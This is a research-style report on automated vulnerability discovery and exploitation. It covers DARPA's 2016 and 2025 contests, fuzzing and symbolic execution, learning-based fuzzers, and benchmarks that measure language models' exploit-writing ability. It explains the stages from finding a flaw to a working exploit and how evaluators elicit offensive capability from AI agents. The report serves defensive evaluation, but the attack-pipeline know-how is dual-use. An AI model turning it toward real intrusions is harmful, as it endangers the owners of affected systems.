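# What automated hacking systems show about narrow and general routes to offensive cyber capability

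## The systems compared and how to read the evidence

Automated hacking systems are programs that search software for security flaws, confirm that the flaws are real, and in some cases repair or exploit them, without a person directing each step. Early systems, such as the entrants in a 2016 contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA, were built from program-analysis tools and could do only this work. Later systems used large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and code. These general models can write an essay or fix a spreadsheet, and can also look for flaws when given the right tools. Many systems now combine language models with program-analysis tools, as the finalists in DARPA's 2025 contest did.

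Offensive cyber capability, the ability to break into computer systems, could therefore come from the security engineering, from the general model, or from how the two are combined. Telling these sources apart takes care because "hacking" covers several kinds of work, and a system can be good at one and poor at another.

### One flaw, from search to attack

Suppose a small company's website lets customers upload photographs. The site passes each one to a free image library that thousands of other sites use. For one rare kind of picture, the library sets aside too little memory. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not intend. The library's maintainers do not know about it, which makes it a zero-day.

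Someone has to search for the library's mistake, and nearly all of the code is harmless. Fuzzing, an old and effective method that requires hardly any reading of the code, runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see which ones break it. Here, a fuzzer would feed the library millions of mangled pictures. The alternative is to read the code, as a human auditor or a language model does. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on flaw-hunting agents, describes the usual order of work as getting to know the target, narrowing the search to the parts worth examining, then forming a hypothesis about a particular flaw. At that point, the auditor or model suspects the library's mistake but hasn't confirmed it.

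The next stage is to produce a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers the flaw, usually by crashing the program. In this case it is a single picture file. Many memory errors cause damage without visible signs, so testers often add a sanitizer, a checker built into a program that reports errors such as reading outside a block of memory. Skipping this stage leaves other people to check the findings. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, closed their bug bounty programme after AI-written reports overwhelmed reviewers with unconfirmed findings.

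A defender with this picture writes a patch, rebuilds the library, checks that the picture no longer crashes it, and reruns the ordinary tests to make sure nothing else broke. An attacker with the same picture starts on an exploit, which is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. The picture only takes the website down for a moment, but an exploit would make the company's server run the attacker's own instructions.

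*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the path to a working exploit into 16 separately checked capabilities on five tiers. An attacker reaches the faulty code, triggers the flaw, gains some control over memory inside a walled-off area, breaks out of that area, and takes over the running program. Along the way, the exploit has to get past modern software's defences, such as shuffling where things sit in memory.

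Even then, the attacker may control only a web server, while the customer records are on another machine. In the last stage, the attacker explores the network, finds a password or a second flaw, and uses it to move to other machines. Most penetration tests also look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than a single one would, according to the *penetration testing* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency.

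Evaluators were late to test multi-step attacks. The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 by questioning models in chat, moved on to capture-the-flag tasks (hacking exercises solved by retrieving a hidden string), and later built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must carry out an attack of many steps. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluations still tested isolated skills.

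Progress at one stage of hacking is weak evidence of progress at another. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. On an index built mostly from exploit-writing benchmarks, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend. Whether it was also much better at finding flaws was harder to tell, because spending on the search had probably jumped at the same time. Research effort is also uneven across stages. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found it concentrated in those that give immediate feedback, with the most work on vulnerability discovery.

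### Narrow systems, general agents and combinations

A narrow system is built or trained only for security tasks. A general agent is a broadly trained language model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line, issuing a command, reading the output and choosing the next command. A combined system uses general models with security-specific tools or training. A "cyber reasoning system" is any fully autonomous system that finds vulnerabilities and proves, patches or exploits them, whether or not it contains a language model, so it can belong to any of these categories.

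Every agent needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up its work and checks its output. A scaffold can be very simple. Lee and Brumley gave each model the same six tools, which fetched the task, ran commands, handled files and submitted attempts for grading. A scaffold can also contain years of expert knowledge about where to look for flaws and in what order.

That makes the borders blurry. A general agent with a command line can start a fuzzer by itself, and a few pages of security advice in its instructions already add some specialised engineering. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) says that most offensive agents of early 2026 follow expert-designed workflows and call outside tools such as network scanners and decompilers (which turn finished programs back into something readable). It forecasts that agents trained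 directly in security environments will come next. Their specialisation would be inside the model, where an outsider cannot easily see it. Readers can therefore infer very little about where a result came from by looking at the model name at the top of a results table.

The word "narrow" is also confusing because people use it in two senses. It can describe what a system's makers built it for or trained it on, or what the system can do.

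Official definitions rely mainly on the first. Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines narrow AI as AI designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones. The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counts any system as general-purpose if it is based on a general-purpose model. By that rule, a 2025 contest entry that can only find and repair bugs is general-purpose because it contains a language model. An earlier edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), applies the term even more broadly, to include AI that performs a wide variety of tasks within a single domain such as structural biology.

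In practice, a system can be general in one sense and narrow in the other. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks and that its skill at them came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. So a system can be very good at a narrow job without narrow training. Broad training also doesn't guarantee broad hacking ability. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI system that finished in the top 3% of a capture-the-flag contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

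The terms "narrow system" and "general agent" describe how a system was developed. Only tests can establish how broad its abilities are.

### Three answers and what each predicts

One answer is that offensive ability comes from specialised systems. In such systems, the expertise is in the tools and workflow, because people who know how flaws arise have divided the job into pieces that any competent model can handle. The security firm Trail of Bits took a similar approach in the 2025 contest. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the firm avoided high-end reasoning models because it believed mid-tier ones suffice once experts have divided the problem well.

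If that is right, a weak model in an expert system should match a strong one. Changing only the model while keeping the rest of the system fixed tests this. But a tie is easy to misread, because the strong model has no room to show an advantage if the tasks are so easy that both models solve nearly all of them, or if the workflow gives the model only small questions.

The rival view is that hacking is mostly programming, reasoning and persistence applied to a particular target, so general agents get their offensive skill from the same source as their other skills. If so, each stronger general model should beat the last in the same simple scaffold, without new security engineering, and an elaborate scaffold should add little. But a developer may add security training between releases, which could account for some of the rise in scores, so rising scores alone are not enough to decide between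 the two views.

The parts may also complement each other. A fuzzer can run quickly and without pause, but it doesn't interpret what a picture file means. A language model can work out the file format, but each attempt costs far more. The model might write a picture that almost reaches the flaw, and the fuzzer might then try thousands of variations until one reaches it. Five of the seven finalists in 2025 passed their models' outputs, including failed attempts, to fuzzers in this way, according to Zhang and colleagues.

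This third answer predicts that the combination will solve tasks that neither part solves alone, which is a stricter test than solving more tasks than either part. If a fuzzer alone proves 10 flaws in a program, a model alone also proves 10, and 4 flaws appear in both sets, then running the two separately and pooling their results gives 10 + 10 − 4 = 16 flaws. That total is higher than 10 only because the two miss different flaws. A 17th flaw would be the first sign that they help each other, provided the combination used no more time or money than the two separate runs did in total.

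All three predictions need to be tested by ablation, which means removing or swapping one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. Contests are a poor way to do this. The 2025 contest scored whole systems, and Chin and colleagues point out that it offered no way to credit a result to any single technique.

Benchmarks can compare models more fairly if their designers plan for it. Lee and Brumley ran models in a plain common scaffold, in the same scaffold with coaching during the run, and in the command-line tool supplied by each model's developer. They also limited each run to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one tool use. A spending limit would have penalised models with high prices, and a time limit would have penalised those with slow servers. Under the two-hour limit of another benchmark, ExploitGym, some models completed about eight times as many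 turns as others.

Low scores deserve as much suspicion as ties, because the evaluator may have failed at elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Bengio and colleagues note that, for some models, outside groups with better scaffolds have reportedly found more cyber capability than pre-release testing had measured. The relative importance of narrow tools and general reasoning may also differ by stage. Fuzzers might do most of the search, for example, while general reasoning does most of the exploit-writing.

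### What defensive contests reveal about offence

Much of the evidence on whole systems comes from contests whose organisers wanted better defence. It also bears on offence, because attackers and defenders do the same work to find and prove a flaw. For example, an image file that crashes an image library demonstrates the same flaw whether its finder reports it or keeps it secret. Bengio and colleagues make the general point that the ability to discover vulnerabilities quickly helps both attackers who want to use them and defenders who want to fix them first.

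Results from the 2025 contest don't show whether a system can go beyond proving a vulnerability to exploiting it. According to Zhang and colleagues, teams could earn points for proofs of vulnerability, patches, verdicts on warnings from code-scanning tools, and bundles that linked these together. Turning a crash into an exploit earned no extra points. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), explains that a proof of concept shows that a bug is reachable or reproducible, but not whether an attacker could do harm with it.

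An attacker often could not use a real flaw to run his own code, which is the gravest outcome. ExploitGym consists of 898 real flaws, each with a proof, and its designers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of them would allow this, even with standard defences switched off. Even a perfect exploit writer would fail on the rest. Contest software also usually has sanitizers built in, which stop the program at the first memory error, before an exploit can go further. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) had to rebuild the ordinary application programs in *ExploitGym* without sanitizers before anyone could attempt an exploit.

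Where a flaw can be exploited, doing so takes skills that crashing the program does not. In 2026, Lee and Brumley tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with its defences on. In the plain scaffold, eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and often crashed the engine, but only one hijacked the program's execution, and on a single flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, managed to run its own code on 18. The results of a contest that scored models only up to the crash would not have shown most of that difference.

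Exploit-writing also has defensive uses. Wang and colleagues observe that it helps defenders judge how severe a flaw is and which patch to apply first. Epoch AI credits Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to its ability to build exploits, which confirm that a suspected flaw is real.

The systems in the 2016 contest exploited flaws as well as patching them, but according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the paper on the system that won in 2025, they worked on simplified programs for a contrived computer architecture. That contest is therefore evidence about automated exploitation of artificial targets, while the newer one is evidence about proving that flaws exist in real software and repairing them. Evidence about exploits against real, defended software has to come from elsewhere.

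## Hand-built program analysis and the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

The seven machines in DARPA's 2016 final contained no language models. Programmers had written the code each machine used to search, attack and repair, and the machines ran it without human help during the contest. The leading entries combined fuzzing and symbolic execution, which compensate for each other's weaknesses.

### The fuzzing loop

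A fuzzer that fed purely random bytes to the image library in the earlier example would get almost nowhere, because the library rejects anything that does not look like a picture. Coverage-guided fuzzers get further by recording which parts of the program each input reaches. A popular one is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL). At least four of the seven finalists used it, according to GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, a retrospective by a company that took part. AFL repeats four steps:

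1. It picks an input from a saved collection, which might begin with one small, valid picture.
2. It changes that input at random, for example by flipping a few bits.
3. It runs the program on the result and records every jump from one block of code to another.
4. It saves the new input if the run made a jump that no earlier run had made, and otherwise discards it. Inputs that crash the program go into a separate pile as findings.

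The last step lets progress accumulate. A mangled picture that happens to pass one check becomes the starting point for thousands of further changes, and some of the resulting files may pass the next check. AFL can therefore build up fairly complicated valid files without a description of the file format.

The loop stalls at checks that allow no partial success. Suppose the library compares four bytes of the file with one exact number and rejects the file if they differ. A random guess succeeds once in 2³² tries, or about 4.3 billion, so a fuzzer making a thousand attempts a second would need about 50 days on average. Getting three of the four bytes right doesn't help, because the program follows the same path as before and AFL doesn't save the input.

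### Symbolic execution and the number of paths

Symbolic execution gets past such a check almost at once. It treats the input bytes as unknowns, works through the program's instructions, and records a condition at each branch, such as "these four bytes equal this number". A constraint solver then finds byte values that satisfy all the conditions along a path, which gives an input that makes the program follow that path.

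This is slow, because the tool has to interpret each instruction and the equations can be hard to solve. The number of paths is a bigger problem. Whenever a branch depends on the input, both outcomes may be possible, and the tool has to follow each. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a short program that compares each of 100 characters with the letter B and misbehaves if exactly 25 match. Each comparison doubles the number of paths, which makes 2¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁰. AFL handles this program much better because it tracks roughly how many times a comparison succeeds and ignores where in the text the matches fall.

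Driller, the paper's tool, uses each technique where the other fails. AFL runs alone until it stops finding new code. A symbolic engine called angr then replays the inputs AFL saved, holding every byte fixed so that there is only one path to follow. At each branch, angr checks whether the other side leads to code AFL never reached. If it does, angr frees the bytes, solves for an input that takes that side, and passes it back to AFL.

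One of the test programs modelled electrical circuits and did nothing until it received a particular 32-bit number. AFL got stuck there after reaching 58 blocks of code. Angr supplied the number, and AFL continued to the next exact check. After three rounds of this help and about two and a quarter hours, Driller found a crash that neither technique had found alone.

Stephens and colleagues ran all three approaches on 126 programs from the contest's qualifying round, with up to 24 hours for each program.

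| Approach | Programs crashed, out of 126 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic execution alone | 16 |
| Fuzzing alone | 68 |
| The two run separately, results pooled | 71 |
| Driller | 77 |

The pooled figure counts the 13 programs that crashed under both techniques only once. Driller crashed all 71 programs in that figure and six more, so its two parts did help each other. The computing budgets were not quite equal. AFL had four processor cores per program both alone and within Driller, but Driller also had a shared pool of 64 cores for the symbolic work. Extra fuzzing would probably not have closed the gap, because a fuzzer is unlikely to guess a value that passes an exact check.

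The gain over plain fuzzing was still modest, at nine programs. AFL got stuck on 41 programs, and angr found inputs that reached new code in only 13 of those. Angr itself found about 15% of the code jumps that Driller discovered in those 13 programs, but AFL found another 57% by working from angr's inputs.

Driller's division of labour between AFL and symbolic execution fails on some programs. If a program checks a hash (a short code computed from the rest of the input), nearly every random change breaks the match. AFL then contributes nothing, and Driller has to rely on symbolic execution alone, with its large number of paths to explore.

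### A contest on a purpose-built operating system

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge began in 2014 with 104 teams. A qualifying round in June 2015 left seven, whose machines competed in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The final lasted 96 rounds and a little over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's archive *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Each machine ran on 64 servers, cut off from its makers. The organisers had written 82 programs for the final and planted flaws in them. The machines received the programs only in compiled form, without source code.

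The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA made for the contest. Ordinary programs rely on the operating system for services such as opening files and sending data, and a symbolic engine needs a hand-written model of each service. Linux has more than 300 of these services, while DECREE had seven and no file storage. Many members of Shellphish, the team that came third, considered DECREE the biggest thing that made the contest possible (Team Shellphish, *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, 2017). GrammaTech point out that DECREE was also a safety measure, because a machine built to attack DECREE programs would be useless if it escaped.

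In each round, every machine defended its own copy of each active program and attacked its rivals' copies. For each program it earned

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program worked properly and fast enough. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the program in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 + *n*/6, where *n* was the number of rivals the machine exploited. A perfect round was worth 400 points per program, and leaving a program alone was worth 200 if no rival exploited it. Installing a patch took the program offline for a round, during which it earned no points.

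The contest called a successful attack a "proof of vulnerability". A crash was enough in the qualifying round, but the final required more. Davidson (2017), in *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, lists two kinds of proof that the final accepted. A machine could show that it controlled both where the program would go next and the contents of one of the processor's registers, or it could read out four bytes of secret data. Both count as exploits, although neither required the attacker to run its own code.

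### Mayhem, Xandra and Mechanical Phish

Mayhem came from ForAllSecure, a company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, and began as a symbolic execution engine. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, 2012) describes a version that produced a working exploit for every bug it reported. For the contest, the team added fuzzing and built the system to pass work back and forth between the two techniques. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018) credits fuzzing with 67% of the bugs Mayhem found and symbolic execution with 33%. He adds that this split understates the contribution of symbolic execution, which often reached promising code where the fuzzer then found the bug.

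Mayhem rewrote programs to add general protections, and when it found a specific bug, it inserted checks at that spot. It then tested the patched versions for speed and correct behaviour before deciding whether to use any of them. If a patch slowed a program by more than 5%, Mayhem might keep the flawed original, because the slowdown would certainly be penalised while the flaw might never be attacked.

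GrammaTech and the University of Virginia built Xandra, which used about 80% of its computing resources for attack. It also paired AFL with a symbolic engine. Its most unusual part filtered the recorded network traffic that DARPA supplied as examples of normal use. These recordings made good starting inputs, but there were thousands and many were repetitive, so a modified copy of AFL kept only those that reached new code.

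Replaying the recordings was also difficult because some programs gave each user a random code to repeat back, and the recorded code was wrong the next time. A person would notice this immediately, but GrammaTech's engineers had to write a routine to handle it. The routine searched each recording for text that appeared in both the program's output and the user's input, treated it as a possible code, and tried replacements until the program went further.

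Shellphish, a group of hackers based at the University of California, Santa Barbara, built Mechanical Phish. It used Driller to find crashes. To turn a crash into an exploit, it replayed the crash symbolically and used the solver to find a changed input that would give it control of the program. This worked for only four kinds of crash, which the team chose because they expected to see them in the contest. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Phish*, call this a "bag of techniques". They estimate that a dozen people spent about three person-years building the system, on top of existing tools such as AFL.

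Its patches were mostly general protections applied to every program, whether or not the machine had found a flaw in it. Some patches also sabotaged rivals' analysis. One contained an instruction that froze a widely used emulator, and during the final it froze the organisers' display system.

### A winner that had stopped attacking

Mayhem won the $2 million first prize, even though Davidson's ranking of the seven machines on each part of the score puts it sixth in both attack and defence. The totals come from *The Only Winning Move*, in which fuzyll (2016) extracted them from DARPA's raw data.

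| Machine | Final score | Defence rank | Attack rank | Availability rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Imaginary idle machine | 258,500 | – | – | – |

The last row is fuzyll's calculation of the score a machine would have earned by doing nothing, which was enough for third place. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues made a similar calculation, got 255,678 points, and also put the idle machine third. Fuzyll's figure may be somewhat too high, because some exploits that failed against patched rivals might have worked on an unpatched machine.

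Mayhem broke down partway through the game, stopped producing new exploits, and was close to idle for much of the day. In fuzyll's round-by-round figures, it was about 11,900 points ahead of the idle machine after 40 rounds and about 11,500 ahead at the end, so it earned its entire margin in the first part of the game. Luck and strategy also affected the results. A few hours before the start, Shellphish decided to install every patch as soon as it was ready, even though each patch meant a round offline. The team estimated that it would have scored 271,506 points and finished first if it had patched only the programs it could exploit.

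The final ranking is therefore a poor measure of offensive skill, and the number of programs exploited is a better one. Mechanical Phish exploited 15 of the 82, and the next best machine exploited 11. Those shares are low for programs with deliberately planted flaws, but the machines worked without human control on software that was new to them. Davidson adds that the machines found and patched contest versions of famous flaws, including Heartbleed, in under five minutes.

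In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), programme manager Mike Walker described the outcome as a proof of principle for automated defence and compared it to the Wright brothers' first flight. It was also a proof of principle for automated offence, since machines with no general intelligence found, exploited and patched flaws unaided, in an environment simplified for them.

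### Mayhem against human teams

The next day Mayhem entered the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, against 14 of the world's best human teams. Before play began, DARPA (2016) published Walker's prediction that Mayhem would finish last, which it did. According to the organisers, LegitBS (2016), Mayhem scored 72,047 points, just behind the next team's 73,368 and far behind the 113,555 scored by the winners, Carnegie Mellon's PPP.

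The organisers had modelled that year's tournament on DARPA's contest so that a machine could take part, so Mayhem lost under rules made for machines. It scored 63% as many points as the winners, but that doesn't mean it was 63% as capable. If passive play earned as much as it had in DARPA's final, a large part of any team's total required no hacking.

Brumley ran ForAllSecure and also mentored PPP, so he knew both sides well, but he had a stake in the company. He reports that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days. He also recalls that PPP's members suspected that a line of code was vulnerable but couldn't work out how to exploit it. Mayhem produced the exploit in a fraction of a second, because it could keep track of more branches and values than any person could hold in mind. In his view, people were better at deciding where to look and at inventing new kinds of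 attack.

Mechanical Phish also helped its makers' human team at DEF CON. It monitored how team members used each program and started its own search from their inputs. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that more than half of the flaws the combined team found came from the machine building on human input. People could help without finding a flaw themselves, because working out what a program was for and using it sensibly led the machine to parts of the code it had not reached by itself.

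### What carried over to ordinary software

Fuzzing needed the least adaptation for use outside the contest, because the teams had borrowed AFL, a fuzzer built for ordinary software. Researchers have since trained neural networks to make some of the choices a fuzzer makes. The finalists in DARPA's 2025 contest, which used real software, still relied on fuzzers.

Symbolic execution also worked outside the contest, at least on programs of moderate size. Brumley describes a study in which Mayhem examined 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux, and found 13,875 new bugs. Even here, Mayhem turned only 250 of the bugs, under 2%, into exploits that would give an attacker a command line. At least some of this work came before the contest. According to ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*, the Carnegie Mellon researchers had reported 1,200 crashes in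 Debian programs before the company prepared for DARPA's final. Brumley later turned Mayhem into a commercial product for defenders and put its offensive functions aside, according to Packet Storm's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon*.

Automatic patching of compiled code transferred less well to software outside the contest. Mechanical Phish took programs apart, changed them and put them back together, which requires telling instructions from data. This was easy with the contest programs because they were small and self-contained, and most were compiled without the optimisations that rearrange code. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues doubt that the method would give satisfactory results on large, real programs. They compare the 2016 machines to the cars in DARPA's first self-driving race, which drove in a desert and would have struggled in a city.

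Mechanical Phish built its exploits from crashes the fuzzer had produced, and if memory wasn't already in the right state, it usually had no way to put it there. A skilled human attacker often uses the program's ordinary functions first to arrange memory so that triggering the flaw does something useful. Mechanical Phish could not go back and add these steps, and giving it more exploit techniques would not have removed this limit.

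## Reinforcement learning and neural networks inside fuzzers

AFL repeatedly chooses which saved input to work on and how to change it. It selects inputs using hand-written rules that favor small ones that run quickly, and it makes many of the changes at random. From the late 2010s, researchers tried replacing these rules with software that learns while the fuzzer runs. Fuzzing suits machine learning because it produces a lot of data, and each run of the program immediately shows which code an input reached.

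### Choosing how to change an input

In reinforcement learning, a learner improves by trial and error. It observes a state, takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. *Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing* (Böttinger, Godefroid and Singh, 2018) applies this method to fuzzing. The state is a short stretch of the input file, usually 32 bytes. An action changes the file, for example by shuffling those bytes, deleting them or copying them elsewhere. The reward is a measurement from running the program on the changed file, such as the number of blocks of code the program reached.

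The learner keeps an estimate, Q(x, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state x. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, x′ is the next state, and max Q(x′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action available there. The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A table of every possible 32-byte state would be too large to store, so a small neural network estimates Q instead. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random.

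Böttinger and colleagues reported results for one program, the PDF text extractor pdftotext, starting from a single document. After 1,000 rounds, the learner earned 7.75% more coverage reward than a fuzzer that picked its actions at random. Rewarding long running times gave a 7% gain in running time, and rewarding both coverage and time raised the gain to 11.3%.

These are small gains over a very weak baseline, and they weren't gains in reaching new code. When the researchers rewarded only blocks that no earlier input had reached, the learner did no better than random choice. It did better only when reaching a block again earned the same reward as reaching it the first time. The fuzzer also restored the original document after every change, so successful changes could not accumulate as they do in AFL.

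A simpler learner can ignore the state and estimate which kinds of change succeed most often on a given program. *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018) takes this approach and reports significant improvements over AFL and two of its variants.

### Choosing which saved input to work on

A gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds has to divide coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that are nearly untried. Mathematicians call this the multi-armed bandit problem. A textbook solution, UCB1, plays each machine once and then always picks the machine a with the highest value of

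Q(a) + C × √(log N / nₐ)

Q(a) is the average reward from machine a so far, N is the total number of plays, and nₐ is the number of plays on machine a. The constant C, usually √2, sets how strongly the rule favours machines with few plays.

In a fuzzer, each saved input corresponds to a slot machine, and one play is a batch of random changes to that input. The reward depends on what code the batch reached. An input's score is its average reward plus a bonus, which is larger for inputs that have had fewer batches. Suppose that after 100 batches, one input has had 50 with an average reward of 0.3, and another has had 10 with an average of 0.1. The first scores 0.3 + 0.43 = 0.73 and the second 0.1 + 0.96 = 1.06, so the fuzzer works on the second. As the second input gets more batches, its bonus shrinks, and if its rewards stay low, the first input will score higher again.

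A plain bandit has no state. *ReFuzz* (2025), a processor fuzzer, uses the coverage reached so far as a state and learns which old tests are most useful at each coverage level.

*EcoFuzz* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that fuzzing breaks two assumptions behind the slot-machine picture. New machines keep appearing, because every discovery adds a saved input, and the odds get worse with each win. If pⱼ is the chance that a random change to an input makes the program follow known path j, then the chance of finding a new path is 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ), where n is the number of known paths. Each discovery adds a term to the sum, which lowers the chance of finding another new path.

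EcoFuzz therefore tries every new input before returning to old ones, and it adjusts the number of attempts each input gets according to how many attempts discoveries have taken so far. The team ran it for 24 hours on each of 14 programs, averaging five runs. It found 214% as many paths as AFL while generating 68% as many test cases. Against AFLFast.new, a stronger descendant of AFL, it found about the same number of paths with 65% as many test cases. Using fewer test cases matters most when each test case is slow to run, as on small internet-connected devices.

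*Reinforcement Learning-based Hierarchical Seed Scheduling for Greybox Fuzzing* (Wang, Song and Yin, 2021) uses a bandit to help a fuzzer pass the exact checks that stop AFL. If a fuzzer also records how close each comparison came to succeeding, it can save an input that gets one of four bytes right and solve the check in stages. Guessing the bytes one at a time takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, compared with billions for all four together. But the fuzzer then saves so many inputs that it doesn't have time to mutate each one enough.

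The fuzzer arranges saved inputs in a tree. Inputs that make the program call the same functions share a branch, which splits first by the jumps the program takes and then by how close the values it compared were. To select an input, the fuzzer uses a modified UCB1 rule to choose a branch at each level until it reaches one.

Rewarding inputs for reaching new code worked poorly here too, because discoveries became so rare that nearly every input's average reward fell towards zero and the rule could no longer distinguish between them. The researchers instead rewarded batches for reaching rare features. If only four test cases have ever reached the rarest feature a batch reaches, the reward is 1/4.

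The researchers tested the scheduler on 180 programs from DARPA's 2016 contest and its qualifying round, running it ten times for two hours on each. It found 77 bugs, while AFLFast found 61. They had chosen the value of C after trials on the same programs, which may have inflated the result. On 20 real open-source programs, a version built on AFL++, AFL's more capable successor, reached more code than ordinary AFL++ on only 10.

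### Neural networks that imitate the program

Bandit algorithms learn which inputs give good results, but not why. In *NEUZZ*, She, Pei and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict which jumps a program would make on a given input, so that the network could indicate which bytes to change.

Their method depends on gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. An ordinary program has no useful gradient at a check for an exact value, because its behaviour stays the same until the input matches and then changes abruptly. A neural network can approximate that abrupt change with a gradual one, which does have a useful gradient. NEUZZ first runs AFL for an hour to collect inputs and trains the network on them. It then picks a jump, calculates which bytes most affect the network's prediction for that jump, and tries many values for those bytes. It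 uses the results as further training data.

NEUZZ's published gains over AFL were large. In 24-hour runs on ten real programs, it reached more new code than AFL on every one, though only slightly more on the smallest. It found 60 bugs, while AFL, the next best of the six fuzzers compared, found 29. In six-hour runs on 50 of DARPA's contest programs, NEUZZ found bugs in 31, Driller in 25 and AFL in 21. But NEUZZ also used a custom compiler step there that exposed checks for exact values, so that comparison doesn't isolate the neural network's contribution.

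### A failed replication and a rebuttal

Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023), in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, tested NEUZZ and a successor called PreFuzz on 23 programs, with 30 runs of 24 hours on each. They also wrote their own version, Neuzz++, which runs the neural network inside AFL++. The comparison included Havoc_MAB, which uses a bandit algorithm to choose combinations of random changes.

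| Fuzzer | What guides its changes | Programs where it reached the most code | Distinct crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | Fixed rules and chance | 2 | 274 |
| AFL++ | Fixed rules and chance | 10 | 7,329 |
| Havoc_MAB | Bandit | 8 | 1,375 |
| NEUZZ | Neural network | 0 | 96 |
| PreFuzz | Neural network and chance | 0 | 92 |
| Neuzz++ | Neural network within AFL++ | 2 | 2,756 |

The coverage column follows the paper's tally, which adds up to 22. The crash column is the sum of the paper's per-program counts, and many of those crashes may share a cause. AFL reached more code than NEUZZ on 20 of the 23 programs, even though NEUZZ also had a graphics processor. The bandit did much better than the neural fuzzers and was second to AFL++ on coverage.

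Nicolae and colleagues found that the network had learned very little. Most inputs trigger only a small share of a program's jumps, so a network can achieve high accuracy by nearly always predicting that a jump will not happen. On pcre2, a text-matching library, the network's predictions were 96% accurate, but only 4% of the jumps it predicted took place. Random guessing would do about as well, because the average input triggered 4.3% of the jumps.

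The method also has trouble targeting unexplored code. NEUZZ's training data includes only jumps that earlier inputs have made, so the network has no output for any other jump, and NEUZZ reaches new ones only by accident.

The network therefore also adds little when combined with an ordinary fuzzer. With all runs pooled, Neuzz++ added less than 0.5% to the jumps AFL++ had found on 16 of the 23 programs. The largest gain was a little over 8%, on a colour-management library.

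Speed may explain part of the gap between the original results and the re-test. A fuzzer can restart the program for every input, or keep it running and pass inputs through memory, which can be up to 20 times faster. Earlier neural fuzzing studies seem to have used the slower method. On four test programs, AFL++ lost more than half its coverage with that method, while the other fuzzers usually lost far less. Even so, Nicolae and colleagues could not reproduce NEUZZ's published lead over AFL by slowing all the fuzzers down.

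NEUZZ's creators rejected the re-test in *Comment on Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024), blaming its results on four mistakes. They report that one bug left NEUZZ in the slow mode while its rivals ran in the fast one, that another crashed its neural network partway through, and that the testers ignored one of the two folders where NEUZZ saves results. They also say the training data was unsuitable because NEUZZ needs inputs that differ by only a few bytes, which it gets by starting from a single file, and the testers often started from many.

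With these problems corrected, NEUZZ reached more code than AFL on all four programs that She and colleagues tested, with five runs on each. Its lead ranged from 2% to 34%, and the two fuzzers ran at about the same speed.

The reply casts doubt on the finding that NEUZZ loses to AFL. It doesn't show that NEUZZ can beat the best ordinary fuzzers, because the new runs left out AFL++. It also doesn't fully answer the results for Neuzz++, a separate implementation that doesn't have the faulty patches but still usually reached less code than AFL++. The objection about training data does apply to Neuzz++, but its network also learned little on libpng, where the testers started from one file.

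### How researchers compare fuzzers

The dispute over NEUZZ is an unusually public example of a common problem in fuzzing research, which is flawed experiments. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) assessed the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every one. Their tests of an existing fuzzer showed that such problems can lead to wrong or misleading conclusions.

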